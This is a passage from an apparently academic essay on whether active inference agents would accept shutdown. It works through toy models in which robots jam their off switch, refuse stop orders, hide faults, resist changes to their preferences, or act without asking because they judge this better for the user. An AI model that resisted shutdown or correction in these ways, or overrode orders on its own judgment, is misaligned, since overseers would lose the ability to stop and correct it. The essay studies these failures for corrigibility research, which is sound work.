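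Thorstad's point about reward maximizers supports this approach. Models of the shutdown problem usually begin when the agent decides whether to tamper with the button. If they began earlier, when people either ask the agent to shut down or don't, an agent that cared about respecting human preferences would probably not see ignoring a request as equivalent to never receiving one. An active inference agent could have the same concern if someone put it in its preferences (C).

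Getting a preference for what people want into C, the agent's prior preferences, is the hard part. *Corrigibility Transformation* (2025) criticizes the off-switch game for relying on an AI that already tries to optimize a human's utility function, which it calls "a difficult open problem". Mistakes can also remove the agent's incentive to follow shutdown commands, as Carey (2017) showed in *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* using scenarios with errors in the programmed reward function. Errors in a generative model could have the same effect. If every hypothesis the agent can entertain about what people want implies that its plan is good, no veto can change its mind, and it will interpret the veto as a mistake.

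Since C is a distribution over observations, a designer also has to decide which observation should indicate that people have got what they want. The designer might choose the press of a button marked "satisfied". The agent could then get the button pressed by doing what people like, by pestering them until they pressed it, or by pressing it itself. Da Costa and colleagues recognize part of this problem. They warn that empathy, meaning the modelling of other agents' mental states, guarantees neither benevolence nor safety, since an agent can use a good model of people to manipulate or deceive them. Even a benevolent agent might deceive people for their own good.

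Another consequence of their proposal is hard to reconcile with corrigibility. They define a person's well-being as the log evidence for that person's model of the world, roughly how well events match what the person expects and prefers, and they would have the agent act to increase it. In their sketch of Asimov's Laws of Robotics, the agent learns to obey people because disobeying them tends to harm them. Such an agent would do what makes people better off "even if these explicitly order otherwise". They suggest limiting what these agents can do until the agents understand people well enough, but an off switch is meant to stop an agent that would override a stop order because it thinks it knows better.

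### When the agent knows something the person doesn't

An agent that wants only what the person wants might still bypass the off switch, even if the person never reasons badly. In *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game*, Garber, Subramani and colleagues (2025) changed the original game so that the person and the AI each see only part of the situation.

In their main example, a user wants to delete some files. The user's operating system is version 1.0 or 2.0 with equal probability, and only the user knows which. The AI has obtained some code that works on just one of the two versions, and only the AI knows which one. It can run the code at once, ask the user, or do nothing, which is worth zero. Running the code has these values:

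| | Code for version 1.0 | Code for version 2.0 |
|---|---|---|
| User has version 1.0 | +3 | −5 |
| User has version 2.0 | −1 | +5 |

If the AI always asks, the user has to decide without knowing what kind of code it is. On version 1.0, running the code is worth −1 on average, so the user refuses. On version 2.0 it's worth 2, so the user agrees. Always asking is therefore worth 1 on average across the four cases. They do better if the AI runs code for version 1.0 without asking, since the worst that can happen is a loss of 1, and asks only about code for version 2.0, which could crash the computer. This is worth 7/4 on average, and Garber and colleagues show that no other arrangement does as well. So a perfectly helpful AI working with a perfectly rational user still sometimes acts without giving the user a chance to stop it.

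They also proved that the AI can always defer without losing anything if the person knows everything it knows, and that it never needs to defer if it knows everything the person knows. Between these extremes, giving the person more information can make the AI defer less. In a variant with three versions of the operating system, the AI always asks when the user can see only the first digit of the version number. When the user can see the whole number, the AI runs one type of code without asking, and the average payoff rises from 1 to 4/3.

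An AI that can tell the person everything it has observed can always defer to them. Limited communication can make the AI defer less. Garber and colleagues constructed games in which letting the AI send one more message takes it from always deferring to almost never deferring. They assume a single round, free feedback, a rational person and a payoff that both sides share, and they say it's unclear how often such cases arise in practice.

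This applies directly to active inference because the framework was designed for agents that see only part of their surroundings, and an agent with many sensors will often know things its operator doesn't. Garber and colleagues answer the objection that the AI in the file example does nothing wrong because it serves the user better by not asking. They say the payoff in the model may leave out some of what people care about, so an AI that avoids shutdown to maximize that payoff could be a problem. People might reasonably want to keep the power to say no even when using it makes them slightly worse off.

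A designer who wants that must make deference a separate part of the agent's objective. *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (2025) does this by ranking several safety goals strictly above the task, and proves that the resulting agent is corrigible in a single round of the partially observable game. An active inference designer could try something similar by making disobedience extremely improbable under C, but because the risk term uses the logarithm of that probability, a small enough chance of disobeying would still add very little to it.

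## The case that it would protect itself

An agent can be curious about what people want and still have a reason to stay on. Even Wen, who thinks active inference favours correction, predicts that his agents would preserve themselves. Other researchers trace self-protection to the theory's account of why things last, to planning over an open-ended future, to the agent's concern for people, or to the way the agent scores changes to its own preferences. These arguments are conceptual, and none is supported by a theorem or an experiment about shutdown, although some simulated agents do act to stay alive.

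### Self-evidencing

The free energy principle describes systems that keep returning to a small set of states, as people do when they get up, have coffee and go to work. In *Am I Self-Conscious?*, Friston (2018) explains this by comparing a drop of oil in a cup of water with a drop of ink. Someone can come back every three minutes and measure the oil drop's diameter, but the ink soon spreads out and leaves nothing to measure.

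Such a system keeps its surprise low by returning to the states it usually occupies, because those are its most probable states. In statistics, the evidence for a model is the probability that the model gives to an observation, so a system with low surprise is producing evidence for a model of itself. Friston credits the philosopher Jakob Hohwy with the term for this, "self-evidencing". *Prefrontal Computation as Active Inference* gives the example of body temperature. A person has to stay near 37°C to exist, so a reading of 37°C is better evidence that the person still exists than a reading of −5°C.

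An agent that can look ahead can avoid surprises before they happen, and Friston lists "being cold, hungry, or dead" among them. His proof is that existing requires keeping surprise low, so a system whose chosen actions didn't keep it low could not exist. *The Universal Optimism of the Self-Evidencing Mind* (Fisher and Hohwy, 2024) puts the belief "I exist" at the top of an existing agent's hierarchy of beliefs. *I am therefore I think* (Friston, 2017) calls it the only tenable belief one can have about oneself. *Designing Ecosystems of Intelligence from First Principles* (Friston, Ramstead and colleagues, 2022) applies the idea to AI and defines intelligence as a system's capacity to generate evidence for its own existence.

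An engineer who took this literally could write "I exist" into C. If C gave not existing a probability of one in a thousand, any plan certain to end in the agent not existing would have a risk of 6.9 nats. This agent would want to stay on even if it had nothing to do, whereas the warehouse robot wants to stay on only so that it can move parcels. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (2025) draws the same distinction between survival as a means and survival as an end in itself.

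But the free energy principle doesn't require the engineer to do this. Friston and colleagues apply their account to everything "from rocks to rockstars". A rock lasts, so one can describe it as gathering evidence for its existence, but it doesn't move to avoid a hammer. Friston, Da Costa and Parr write in *Some Interesting Observations on the Free Energy Principle* (2021) that movement towards probable states "can be read as" seeking evidence for existence. A system can fit that reading without a preference for survival in C.

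Friston's proof has the same limit, because it covers only things that have lasted. A machine's usual states may also include being off. Suppose the warehouse robot runs for ten hours a day and is off for the other fourteen. It's off 58 percent of the time, so being off is less surprising (0.54 nats) than being on (0.88 nats). A robot that resisted its evening shutdown would depart from its usual pattern. A permanent shutdown would end the pattern, but so would a broken motor, and the description alone gives the robot no reason to prevent either.

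Fisher and Hohwy also think that an agent's wishes are not fixed. They write that one can wish for "doom and gloom" and then act to make it come true. Nave, in *A Drive to Survive*, doubts that the principle fully explains even living things. She argues that their purposive behaviour goes beyond the principle's central requirement, which is that a living system maintain the same, most likely pattern of activity.

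Selection could still produce agents that protect themselves. If people run many different agents for years and a few resist shutdown, those few will be overrepresented among the agents still running. This doesn't depend on active inference, though. People also decide which agents to copy, and if they copy the ones that shut down when asked, selection favours compliance.

### Leventov's argument about an open-ended future

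Roman Leventov's argument, from 2022, is about planning, and it goes roughly like this:

1. Active inference doesn't fix how far ahead an agent plans. Leventov thinks the natural period is the agent's whole lifetime, which for an AI could be indefinite.
2. Over an indefinite future, total expected free energy is infinite. The agent can still make progress by learning to plan further ahead and to carry out its plans better.
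3. Leventov therefore equates instrumental convergence with minimizing expected free energy.
4. Humans have an implicit prior that they are agents that minimize free energy. This is a preference about an abstract hidden state, the kind of agent one is.
5. An AI with this prior could, in some situations, put it above the priors that its designers added for alignment. Even if nobody wrote it in, a sufficiently intelligent agent would probably form the belief by reading about active inference.

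Leventov was unsure about much of this, including whether the fourth step had any non-trivial content and whether advanced AI systems had to be active inference agents. His follow-up, *The two conceptions of Active Inference*, separates active inference as a design for agents from active inference as a theory of what agency is. He says the theory of agency "exactly equals instrumental convergence", but that engineers may want an agent to have other characteristics too. The theory in its most general form doesn't specify where prior preferences come from, and he suggests engineers might want to control that.

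The third step is too strong. Better planning helps an agent get whatever C favours, and survival is only sometimes part of that. If C put nearly all its probability on having shut down by Friday, the agent would plan to be off by then. A longer life doesn't automatically improve the score either. With a finite set of possible observations, neither risk nor ambiguity can be negative, so no time step can lower the total, and each berry the berry picker takes from the left bush adds 0.36 nats. Whether living longer is better or worse then depends on how the agent's model scores the time it spends switched off.

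The last two steps confuse a belief with a preference. An agent might learn from a textbook that it minimizes free energy, just as people learn that they digest food. If C is fixed, this changes the agent's beliefs about itself but not its preferences. The belief also gives the agent no reason to choose one action over another, because it minimizes expected free energy by choosing whichever plan has the lowest G, even if that plan is to shut down.

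To get a conflict with the alignment priors, the agent needs a preference for *remaining* a free energy minimizer. Suppose C gives 99 percent to obeying stop orders and, independently, some probability to still running afterwards. The agent then receives a stop order. It knows exactly what will follow from each choice, so only risk matters. These scores are an illustration, not a published result:

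| Probability that C gives to still running | G if it obeys | G if it refuses |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 2.31 | 4.71 |
| 99.9% | 6.92 | 4.61 |

It obeys in the first case and refuses in the second. So Leventov is right that a preference for remaining such an agent could override an alignment prior, but someone or something has to put that preference into C and make it strong enough.

Learning could give an agent a preference against shutdown. In *The two conceptions of Active Inference*, Leventov mentions a narrower form of the theory in which the agent infers its preferences like any other belief. Suppose an agent learns its preferences, C, by counting what it observes, and starts with one imaginary count each for "running" and "shutting down". After 10,000 steps without a shutdown, C gives shutting down a probability of 1 in 10,002, and a plan certain to end in shutdown has a risk of 9.2 nats.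 The agent now strongly prefers to avoid shutdown, only because nobody has ever shut it down. Its designers could weaken this preference by switching it off regularly during training, provided the agent records those shutdowns as observations.

### Asimov's Three Laws

Da Costa and colleagues derive self-protection from concern for people. Their example is Isaac Asimov's fictional Three Laws of Robotics. The First Law forbids a robot to injure a human being or allow one to come to harm through inaction. The Second requires it to obey people's orders unless they conflict with the First. The Third requires it to protect its own existence unless that conflicts with either of the other two.

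Harm in their sketch is the negative of well-being, so it grows as events become less probable under a person's model of the world. If someone gave an event a 5 percent chance and it happens, the event causes that person 3.0 nats of harm. To get the First Law, they give the robot preferences about nothing except this quantity, here written h:

G(π) = D( Q(h|π) ‖ C(h) ) + E H( P(o|h) )

C gives low harm a higher probability than high harm, for instance by decreasing exponentially as harm grows. The robot therefore acts to keep harm low, and the ambiguity term leads it to find out how people are doing.

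They then put the rest of the world back into the formula with flat preferences, so the robot starts out indifferent between obeying and disobeying, and between being on and being off. It then learns from experience whichever preferences best serve the First Law. It observes that disobedience causes harm, presumably because a person who gives an order expects the robot to follow it, so it learns to obey. It also observes that it has to exist to prevent harm, so it "might learn to protect its own existence".

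#### When the robot would refuse an order

The derivation gives the robot a reason to obey and a reason to refuse. Suppose a person tells the robot to switch off and is 95 percent sure that it will. Refusing would cause the person 3.0 nats of harm, and obeying would cause only 0.05. But the robot also thinks it spares the person 1 nat of harm for every hour it stays on. If each nat of harm adds one nat to its score, and the robot is certain of these figures, it obeys when two hours of work remain, because obeying scores 2.05 and refusing scores 3.0. When five hours remain, obeying scores 5.05, so it refuses. The break-even point is just under three hours.

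So a robot that plans further ahead has more reason to resist. In Da Costa and colleagues' sketch, the robot plans as far ahead as it thinks the person does. Da Costa and colleagues expect a robot that serves several people to adopt the longest planning horizon among them. They also suggest treating each person's well-being equally and independently, which means adding up the harms. If the robot spared ten people 1 nat an hour each, it would refuse one person's order to switch off whenever more than about 18 minutes of work remained.

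Asimov's ranking of the laws doesn't prevent this. Self-protection, the Third Law, ranks below obeying orders, but obeying orders ranks below the First Law, which forbids a robot from allowing harm through inaction. A robot that is switched off can't act, so if it believes that people would be worse off without it, it can refuse shutdown under the First Law without relying on the Third.

The definition of harm can also remove the robot's main reason to obey. If the robot has refused so often that the person thinks another refusal is 60 percent likely, refusing causes 0.51 nats of harm and obeying causes 0.92. A definition based only on what the person wants would avoid this, but Da Costa and colleagues treat a person's expectations and preferences as the same thing.

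#### Whether the robot is corrigible

This robot doesn't meet Soares and colleagues' definition. It tolerates shutdown only when it thinks that refusing would do more harm. It also has a reason to prevent the order, because it could then keep running without disobeying. It might hide a fault that would lead its operator to switch it off. It would repair a broken off switch only if it expected the repair to reduce harm.

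It does better by Thorstad's standard, which requires compliance only in specified circumstances, such as when the agent's actions would lead to an existential catastrophe. If a robot foresaw such a catastrophe, the First Law would give it a reason to stop. But people would most need the switch when the robot wrongly thought its plan was good for them, and then the First Law would give it no such reason.

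The robot may also keep protecting itself after the original reason has gone. It starts protecting itself so that it can help people, but it stores what it learns as a preference. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* describes an extreme case of this kind of mistake, in which a person's final goal is for an agent to shut down. If the agent treats the steps towards shutdown as rewarding in themselves, it may stay on indefinitely to keep taking them.

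Da Costa and colleagues don't offer the Three Laws as a practical solution, and they say building such agents beyond toy examples is a long way off. Still, the sketch matters to the case for self-protection because it ends with a preference for survival that it didn't start with.

### Resistance to new preferences

An agent could accept shutdown and still protect itself in other ways. *SurvAIval* (2026), a paper on measuring self-preservation in AI agents, counts resistance to replacement, restriction and retraining as well as to shutdown. For an active inference agent, retraining could mean changing C.

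A berry picker that could foresee such a change would have a reason to block it, because it would judge a future of sour berries by its current preference for sweet ones. Kiefer (2025) makes the general point in *On the possibility of deep alignment* that an agent can consider changing its reward function, but it decides whether to do so using the function it has now.

Southan, Ward and Semler question whether rational agents must protect their goals in this way. In *A timing problem for instrumental convergence* (2025), they argue that an agent can abandon a goal without being irrational in the sense of neglecting the means to its ends. Before the change, it can pursue the goal fully. Afterwards, the goal is no longer one of its ends, so it has no duty to pursue it.

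This may be right about rationality, but it doesn't help much with the berry picker, whose planning formula applies today's C to tomorrow's berries whether or not rationality requires that.

A designer could change the formula so that the agent scores each future berry by the preferences it will have at that time. After the edit, it would prefer sour berries and get them from the third bush nine times in ten, which scores 0.36, the same as before. The agent would then have no reason to resist the edit, but it would have a reason to rewrite its own preferences. If it changed C from 80 percent sweet to 90 percent sweet, C would match what the left bush already provides, and its score would improve to 0.33 without any change in the berries. Soares and colleagues ran into a similar difficulty when they tried to set the payoff for shutdown.

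### Survival as one goal among several

Thorstad objects that an agent may have other goals that conflict with survival, and this objection applies to most of these cases. The argument from instrumental convergence therefore needs a stronger premise, that survival helps with a wide range of *sets* of goals and not just a wide range of single goals, which is much harder to show.

In active inference, C partly balances an agent's goals against each other. It assigns a probability to every observation in the model, so it can hold many goals at once and weight each one. In the example of the stop order, the agent preferred to keep running in both rows of the table, but it refused to stop only when that preference was stronger than its preference for obeying. Knowing only that it preferred to keep running would not have been enough to predict its choice.

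The objection shows that the argument needs a premise about what C contains, but it doesn't show that the premise is usually false. The warehouse robot, for example, has no goals that count against its survival.

Thorstad adds that the argument's conclusion is too weak to support fears of an existential catastrophe. Those fears would be justified only if agents resisted shutdown in the particular situations where their actions would lead to a catastrophe. But a catastrophe would set back many goals, including ordinary ones. A berry picker about to burn down the orchard would have its own reason to stop if its model predicted the fire.

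### Whether agency is a drive to survive

Active inference describes agents that keep certain variables close to target values. Those variables would normally go far out of range before the agent was destroyed, so Kiefer accepts that this objective could lead an agent to "want" to avoid death. But he thinks this describes only half of what motivates living things, and he rejects the idea that agency is at bottom a drive for self-preservation "come what may", at least for a narrow notion of the self.

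The other half is a tendency towards variety, which he identifies with entropy, a measure of how many different states a system might be in. On his account, living things maximize entropy within constraints. Hunger, fear and the other drives of a species are constraints that shape a more general tendency, which doesn't favor any particular form. He writes that holding on to one local structure no matter what is characteristic of cancer.

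Kiefer supports this by pointing out that living things can change what controls them. People alter their habits and, through long practice such as meditation, some of their deeper responses. He cites research that found lasting changes even in innate fear responses. He grants that someone may take up meditation for a definite benefit, and so may be acting on their current goals. But the change can go far beyond anything they foresaw, and he thinks only a tendency towards entropy can explain this open-endedness.

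This is a philosophical argument, and its central claim would be hard to test. Kiefer acknowledges that much of what animals do plainly keeps them alive. Calling survival a constraint on a deeper tendency doesn't weaken the constraint, so a deer would run from a wolf just as fast on either account.

The argument also leaves out nearly every active inference agent built so far. Kiefer limits it to systems whose physical fluctuations directly carry out their thinking, so that the software lasts only as long as the hardware. He excludes agents simulated on digital computers, even those programmed to minimize free energy, because they run on a fixed program that, in his view, they have no motive to revise. If he is right, the agents people can currently build lack the flexibility that might make an agent less attached to itself. He also expects that machines with real motivation would raise worries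 about self-interest.

Even in the kind of machine he has in mind, openness to change would not be the same as corrigibility. An agent that could revise any of its preferences might stop preferring to survive, but it might also stop preferring to do what people ask.

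## The case that the framework settles neither

The agents in the examples so far accept shutdown under some preferences and resist it under others, although the formula for G stays the same. Some researchers think there is no more general answer. On their view, knowing that an agent minimizes free energy doesn't let you predict how it will respond to an off switch unless you also know its model of the world and its preferences. Arguments for this view come both from people who build active inference agents and from people who think the framework adds nothing.

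### Preferences that make either behaviour optimal

Suppose one machine blocks its off switch nine days in ten and presses it on the tenth, and another does the reverse. To describe both as active inference agents, an observer needs only two observations, "running" and "off". If each plan is certain to lead to one of these, ambiguity is zero, and a plan's G is minus the logarithm of the probability that C gives to its outcome.

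| | Machine that usually blocks | Machine that usually presses |
|---|---|---|
| Probability of "running" in C | 90% | 10% |
| Probability of "off" in C | 10% | 90% |
| G if it blocks the switch | 0.11 | 2.30 |
| G if it presses the switch | 2.30 | 0.11 |
| Probability of blocking | 0.90 | 0.10 |

The observer can do this for any machine with these two options. With certain outcomes and a precision of 1, an agent chooses each plan with exactly the probability that C gives to its outcome. If a machine blocks its switch on 70 days out of 100, the observer puts 70 percent on "running" and the description fits. (This calculation follows from the definitions and is not a published result.)

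The complete class theorem is a much more general result from the 1940s. As Friston, Adams and Montague (2012) state it in *What is value—accumulated reward or evidence?*, any admissible decision rule is Bayes-optimal for at least one pair of prior beliefs and cost function. A decision rule turns observations into actions. It's admissible if no other rule does at least as well in every possible state of the world and better in some, and Bayes-optimal if it has the lowest expected cost given the beliefs.

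The "admissible" condition rules out some behaviour if the costs are fixed. If only parcels count, a robot that jams its switch and then turns itself off isn't admissible, because it would move at least as many parcels by ignoring the switch and working, whatever its operator did. But an observer who can choose the robot's preferences (C) can make even this behaviour optimal by writing a C that favours a switched-off robot with a jammed switch. Looser versions of the theorem leave the condition out. According to *The Active Inference Model of Coherence Therapy*, the theorem suggests that any behaviour, even a pathological one, is "Bayes Optimal" under some prior belief.

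Friston, Adams and Montague add that more than one pair of beliefs and costs may explain the same behaviour. A third machine might prefer to keep running but wrongly believe that pressing the switch keeps it on. It gives pressing a G of 0.11 and blocking a G of 2.30, the same values as the machine that prefers to be off. Nobody could tell the two apart by watching them press. But if both machines learned what the switch does, the mistaken one would stop pressing and the other would continue.

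### A tautology at the starting point

Active inference researchers present this breadth as an advantage. *Sophisticated Inference* (2020) describes most, and arguably all, accounts of optimal behaviour as special cases of active inference. But if active inference covers every kind of optimal agent, it covers both those that resist shutdown and those that don't.

Da Costa and colleagues, whose sketch of Asimov's laws ended with a robot that protects itself, call it a "tautology" that a system's most likely behaviour maximizes the evidence for a generative model. This model is the probability distribution over everything that happens in the system and around it, so whatever the system is likely to do is probable under the model by definition. For building agents, they write that behaviour is "a function of and only of the generative model", and that choosing the right model is an open problem.

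Their definition of alignment is just as general. An agent is aligned with a person if its behaviour is probable under that person's model of the world. They point out that a rock at rest meets this definition without being helpful. A rock also never resists shutdown, which is why Thornley's list requires an agent to pursue its goals competently. Bad behaviour can also meet the definition. If a robot jams its off switch every evening, it becomes better aligned in this sense as its operator comes to expect it.

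Reward maximization is open to a similar objection. Friston, Adams and Montague argue that the usual theory is circular because it explains optimal behaviour as maximizing value, then defines value as whatever optimal behaviour maximizes. So we can't predict whether a reward maximizer would accept being shut down either, until someone specifies its reward.

The usual argument that reward maximizers would resist shutdown avoids this problem by making a claim about almost all utility functions. Someone could try the same with C. Suppose an agent can bring about any one of ten observations for certain, and nine of them are possible only while it's running. If C is drawn at random, without favouring any observation in advance, the agent's most preferred observation will be one of those nine in 90 percent of cases, and the agent will stay on. This toy calculation proves little about real agents,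 because designers don't choose preferences at random and the answer depends on how many observations count as "off". But it does expose a gap in the neutral view, because the framework can allow both behaviours without making them equally likely.

### Critics in AI alignment

The alignment researcher Steven Byrnes's main complaint in *Why I'm not into the Free Energy Principle* is that the principle is a tautology. He accepts that tautologies can be useful, since mathematical theorems are tautologies in his sense and physicists rely on Noether's theorem. But he has yet to see a specific claim about the brain that is easier to discuss with the free energy principle than without it. He doesn't object to the hypothesis that part of the brain performs approximate Bayesian inference, because that could turn out to be false.

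Byrnes suggests a test for claims that the principle implies some behaviour. The principle's premises are something like "it's a thing with homeostasis and bodily integrity", so if a very simple thing meets them and doesn't behave that way, the principle doesn't imply the behaviour. An ordinary thermostat seems to meet them, since it keeps a room near a set temperature and holds together for years, but it does nothing to stop someone unplugging it. A thermostat with a backup battery keeps running when unplugged. So it would be a mistake to infer from the principle alone that an agent would accept shutdown or that it would resist.

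Byrnes also uses thermostats to argue that the vocabulary of prediction makes a system harder to reason about. One can say that a thermostat "predicts" a constant temperature and that the heater makes the prediction come true. But he bets that people who think in those terms will struggle to say what happens if the spring is sticky, or if two thermostats must both call for heat before the heater turns on, while people who think of a feedback loop will answer easily. What happens when someone tries to shut an agent down is the same sort of question, because the answer depends on how the agent is wired.

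His distinction between implicit and explicit prediction matters more for shutdown. The thermostat's "prediction" is only a way of describing it, whereas a weather-forecasting computer calculates what will happen. The warehouse robot jams its switch because it has forecast what will happen if it doesn't. A system that makes no such forecast might still resist by reflex or by design, but it can't work out that resisting would help. Calling both kinds of system predictive hides this difference.

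Byrnes later added that people can want things they don't expect and expect things they don't want, which he thinks is incompatible with the foundations of active inference. This objection is weaker against engineered agents, whose designers keep the agent's forecasts separate from its preferences (C).

*A reply to Byrnes on the Free Energy Principle*, by Roman Leventov, goes through Byrnes's criticisms point by point and finds none of them both valid and strong. Yet Leventov also thinks active inference is "doomed" as a general theory of agency, as Newtonian mechanics is, though still useful. Newton's laws don't predict an orbit until someone specifies the forces, so a defender can accept this comparison and still agree that the principle alone predicts nothing about shutdown.

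Abram Demski, another alignment researcher, has objected that there are many ways to extend a theory of prediction to cover action. Demski thinks at least one of them can reproduce expected-utility planning perfectly, which makes the choice between active inference and expected utility a matter of theoretical taste. If that's right, some active inference agents will do exactly what the warehouse robot does, including jamming the switch. Anyone who argues that the framework by itself makes agents corrigible would have to show why these agents aren't counterexamples.

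#### A former contributor's view

Beren Millidge worked on active inference for a PhD and now doubts that it has much to add to reinforcement learning, the branch of AI that trains agents on rewards. In *A Retrospective on Active Inference* (2024), Millidge describes using deep neural networks to scale active inference agents up from small grid worlds, with results similar to those of deep reinforcement learning. Millidge concluded that the two approaches are "essentially isomorphic". They differ in how they write reward into a probability model, and algorithms from one can be used in the other.

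If so, switching frameworks changes the notation more than it changes the shutdown problem. A designer who would give a reward maximizer a bad reward function can give an active inference agent an equally bad C. The two objectives still differ, and the later comparison with reward maximization covers the conditions under which that difference matters.

Millidge also concluded that the information-seeking term in G doesn't follow directly from standard Bayesian inference, and that existing derivations were either incorrect or largely assumed their conclusion. A newer derivation by de Vries gets G from ordinary variational inference by giving the agent extra "epistemic" priors. One favours plans that leave many future states possible, and the other favours states in which observations are informative. De Vries argues that this kind of exploration also emerges when agents are nested inside larger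 agents. Still, in this derivation, the designer builds in the curiosity that was supposed to make an agent ask before acting.

Millidge's verdict is not entirely negative, and it covers the literature only up to about 2021. Millidge argues that many alignment worries come down to an AI ignoring or misjudging its uncertainty about things like its own utility function, and that Bayesian methods could help. This supports part of the case for asking before acting, but it is an argument for representing uncertainty well, which a reward maximizer can also do, as the robot in the off-switch game does.

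### Gaps in the derivation from physics

The mathematical support for self-evidencing comes from a derivation that puts a Markov blanket, made up of sensory and active states, between a system's internal and external states. The derivation requires that the internal states add no information about the external states once the blanket states are known, that the system's movement take the form of descending a free energy, and that the internal states work as beliefs about the external states.

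Biehl, Pollock and Kanai (2020), in *A Technical Critique of Some Parts of the Free Energy Principle*, found problems with all of these steps. Some papers define a blanket by which states directly influence which others, some define it by statistical independence, and neither definition implies the other. Biehl and colleagues proved by counterexample that the original free energy lemma, which rewrites the system's movement as descending a free energy, is wrong when taken at face value. The lemma holds if the beliefs may depend on the blanket states as well as the internal ones, but then it is trivially true. They therefore consider the Bayesian interpretation insufficiently justified.

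Friston, Da Costa and Parr replied in *Some Interesting Observations on the Free Energy Principle* that the counterexamples affect only one form of the equations and leave the lemma's assumptions intact. They also limited the principle to blankets that arise from sparse coupling, meaning that many parts of the system don't influence each other directly. They acknowledged that early formulations hadn't made this restriction explicit.

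Another problem concerns solenoidal flows, which move a system without making its state more or less probable, like a marble circling a bowl at a constant height. According to *A Mathematical Walkthrough and Discussion of the Free Energy Principle* (2021), the lemma as then stated appears to require that no such flow link the internal, external, sensory and active states to one another. The paper calls this an "extremely strong condition".

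In *How particular is the physics of the free energy principle?*, Aguilera, Millidge and colleagues (2021) examined the simplest suitable systems, which are linear, noisy and weakly coupled, and found that the conditions hold only for a very narrow range of parameters. Systems that meet the conditions also lack the asymmetries between perception and action that are normal in living things.

Aguilera and colleagues found another gap that bears more directly on shutdown. The derivation treats a system's average movement over many histories as if it described how the system's average state changes from a particular starting point. The two are not generally equal, even in linear systems, because what a system does next depends on its past. They compare this to saying that a population of organisms maximizes its fitness on average, which reveals little about what one animal will do. Similarly,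 a theorem about average drift wouldn't predict what a particular robot will do when its operator tries to shut it down.

Ramstead and Sakthivadivel (2022), in *Some Minimal Notes on Notation and Minima*, accepted that Aguilera and colleagues had found an ambiguity, but argued that they had misinterpreted the relation between surprise and free energy. *Sparse coupling and Markov blankets* (2022), another reply, suggests that blankets should generally appear in systems whose parts interact only over short distances. Da Costa (2023), in *Probabilistic Principles for Biophysics and Neuroscience*, says it has become clear that the proper boundary is a blanket over whole trajectories rather than over states at one moment. It is still a conjecture, with only partial proofs, that this also produces the older kind of blanket, over states, in large nonlinear systems.

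Recent work hasn't ended the dispute. *Dynamic Markov Blanket Detection for Macroscopic Physics Discovery* (2025) attributes many of the criticisms to an earlier focus on static blankets and proposes boundaries that can move and exchange matter. *Does a Flux-Defined Markov Blanket Screen Self-Replicating Gray–Scott Spots?* (2026) tests the strict condition on simulated chemical spots that copy themselves. The inside and outside of a spot remained statistically dependent even given the flux and concentration at its boundary. A boundary that looks natural can evidently fail the test, but this doesn't refute the principle, since defenders can still reply that a blanket needs some thickness.

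#### Where the boundary is

*The Emperor's New Markov Blankets*, by the philosopher Jelle Bruineberg and colleagues, accepts Markov blankets as a tool for analysing statistical models but objects to treating them as real boundaries between an organism and its surroundings. In a commentary on that article, *Making life & mind as clear as possible, but not clearer*, the neuroscientist Gomez-Marin warns that metaphors turned into mathematical models "can become mindless metaphysics". *Living models or life modelled?* (Van Es, 2020) similarly argues that the models belong to the scientists who use them, and that it's a mistake to assume organisms have them too. *On the Map-Territory Fallacy Fallacy* (Ramstead, Sakthivadivel and Friston, 2022) answers that accusing the theory of confusing a map with the territory is itself a fallacy.

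Shutdown is hard to analyze in practice because the same events can be described with different boundaries. If the boundary goes around the robot, switching it off every night might look like a threat to something that persists. If the boundary goes around the whole warehouse, the nightly shutdown is part of how the warehouse stays in its usual condition. Da Costa and colleagues note that active inference models usually draw the boundary around an agent's brain and treat its body as part of the environment. By that convention, a robot's off switch would be outside the agent.

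#### What the gaps mean for an engineered agent

A programmer can still build a robot that picks the plan with the lowest G. Biehl and colleagues say the problems they found don't affect approaches that assume a free-energy-minimizing agent from the start. Aguilera and colleagues make a similar allowance for theories such as active inference, but add that these theories draw a good deal of "intellectual and rhetorical support" from the mathematics. De Vries tells engineers they can skip the derivation if they are willing to take the principle as given.

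Bruineberg's objection matters even less here. An engineered agent literally contains a model that its designer built, and the designer also set its boundary by deciding where the sensors and actuators begin.

So the technical critiques count against the argument that an AI would defend itself simply because it is a thing that lasts. They give no reason to expect that a robot whose preferences in C include staying on would let people switch it off.

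### Testing a model instead of the principle

Defenders of active inference accept much of this. Friston, in *The Physics of 'As If'*, notes how often the foundational papers use phrases like "as if" and "appears to". Defenders usually argue that the principle is a way of describing things and was never meant to be falsifiable, while the models researchers build with it make testable predictions.

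The best-developed example comes from psychiatry. *Computational psychiatry*, a review, concedes that one could read the complete class theorem as a licence for "just so" stories, in which a researcher invents whatever beliefs would explain a patient's choices. But it also argues from the theorem that if some set of prior beliefs explains the patient's behaviour, a researcher can try to find out which. *Computational Phenotyping in Psychiatry* gives a worked example with simulated choices. The researcher specifies a full model of the task, estimates the preferences that best explain the choices, and can compare the model with alternatives, such as one in which the subject keeps learning.

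The same method would improve the argument about shutdown. Specifying an agent's four components implies a definite probability that it will block its switch, while saying only that it minimizes free energy is compatible with any response. An experimenter can test the prediction by running repeated trials and counting how often the agent blocks the switch. If the prediction fails, something in the stated model is wrong. An explicit model also distinguishes agents that behave alike for different reasons, such as one that presses its switch because it prefers to be off and one that presses it because it has a false belief about what the switch does.

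However, behaviour can reveal only so much. *Path integrals, particular kinds, and strange things* (2022) states that whether such a description fits a system's internal workings "cannot be answered", because the theory treats internal states as inaccessible from outside. Unlike psychiatrists, engineers can open the program and read a C that someone wrote by hand.

If C is a neural network, though, the agent's owners may have to infer its preferences from what it does, and they would learn nothing about its preference on being shut down by watching it do ordinary work. Suppose two warehouse robots have the same preferences among the things that can happen while they're running, but one robot's C assigns being off a probability of 1 in 10 and the other's assigns it 1 in a million. As long as every plan has the same chance of ending in shutdown, this difference changes the G of every plan by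 the same amount, so the robots would make the same choices and deliver parcels identically for years.

The two robots would behave differently the first time one of their plans could affect the switch. A plan certain to end in shutdown has a risk of 2.3 nats for the first robot and 13.8 for the second. If jamming the switch adds 5 nats to G, perhaps because C assigns tampering a low probability, the first robot leaves the switch alone and the second jams it. This follows from the formula for G, though it isn't a published result. No amount of data about parcels would distinguish the robots, so owners who can't read C would have to test them on shutdown itself.

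## How the agent represents being switched off

The two robots that deliver parcels identically for years differ only in the probability that C assigns to being off. That probability has an effect only if the robot's model represents being off, which a designer can do in several ways or leave out. Depending on that choice, the same formula produces a robot that jams its switch or one that tries to get it pressed.

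### One switch and two plans

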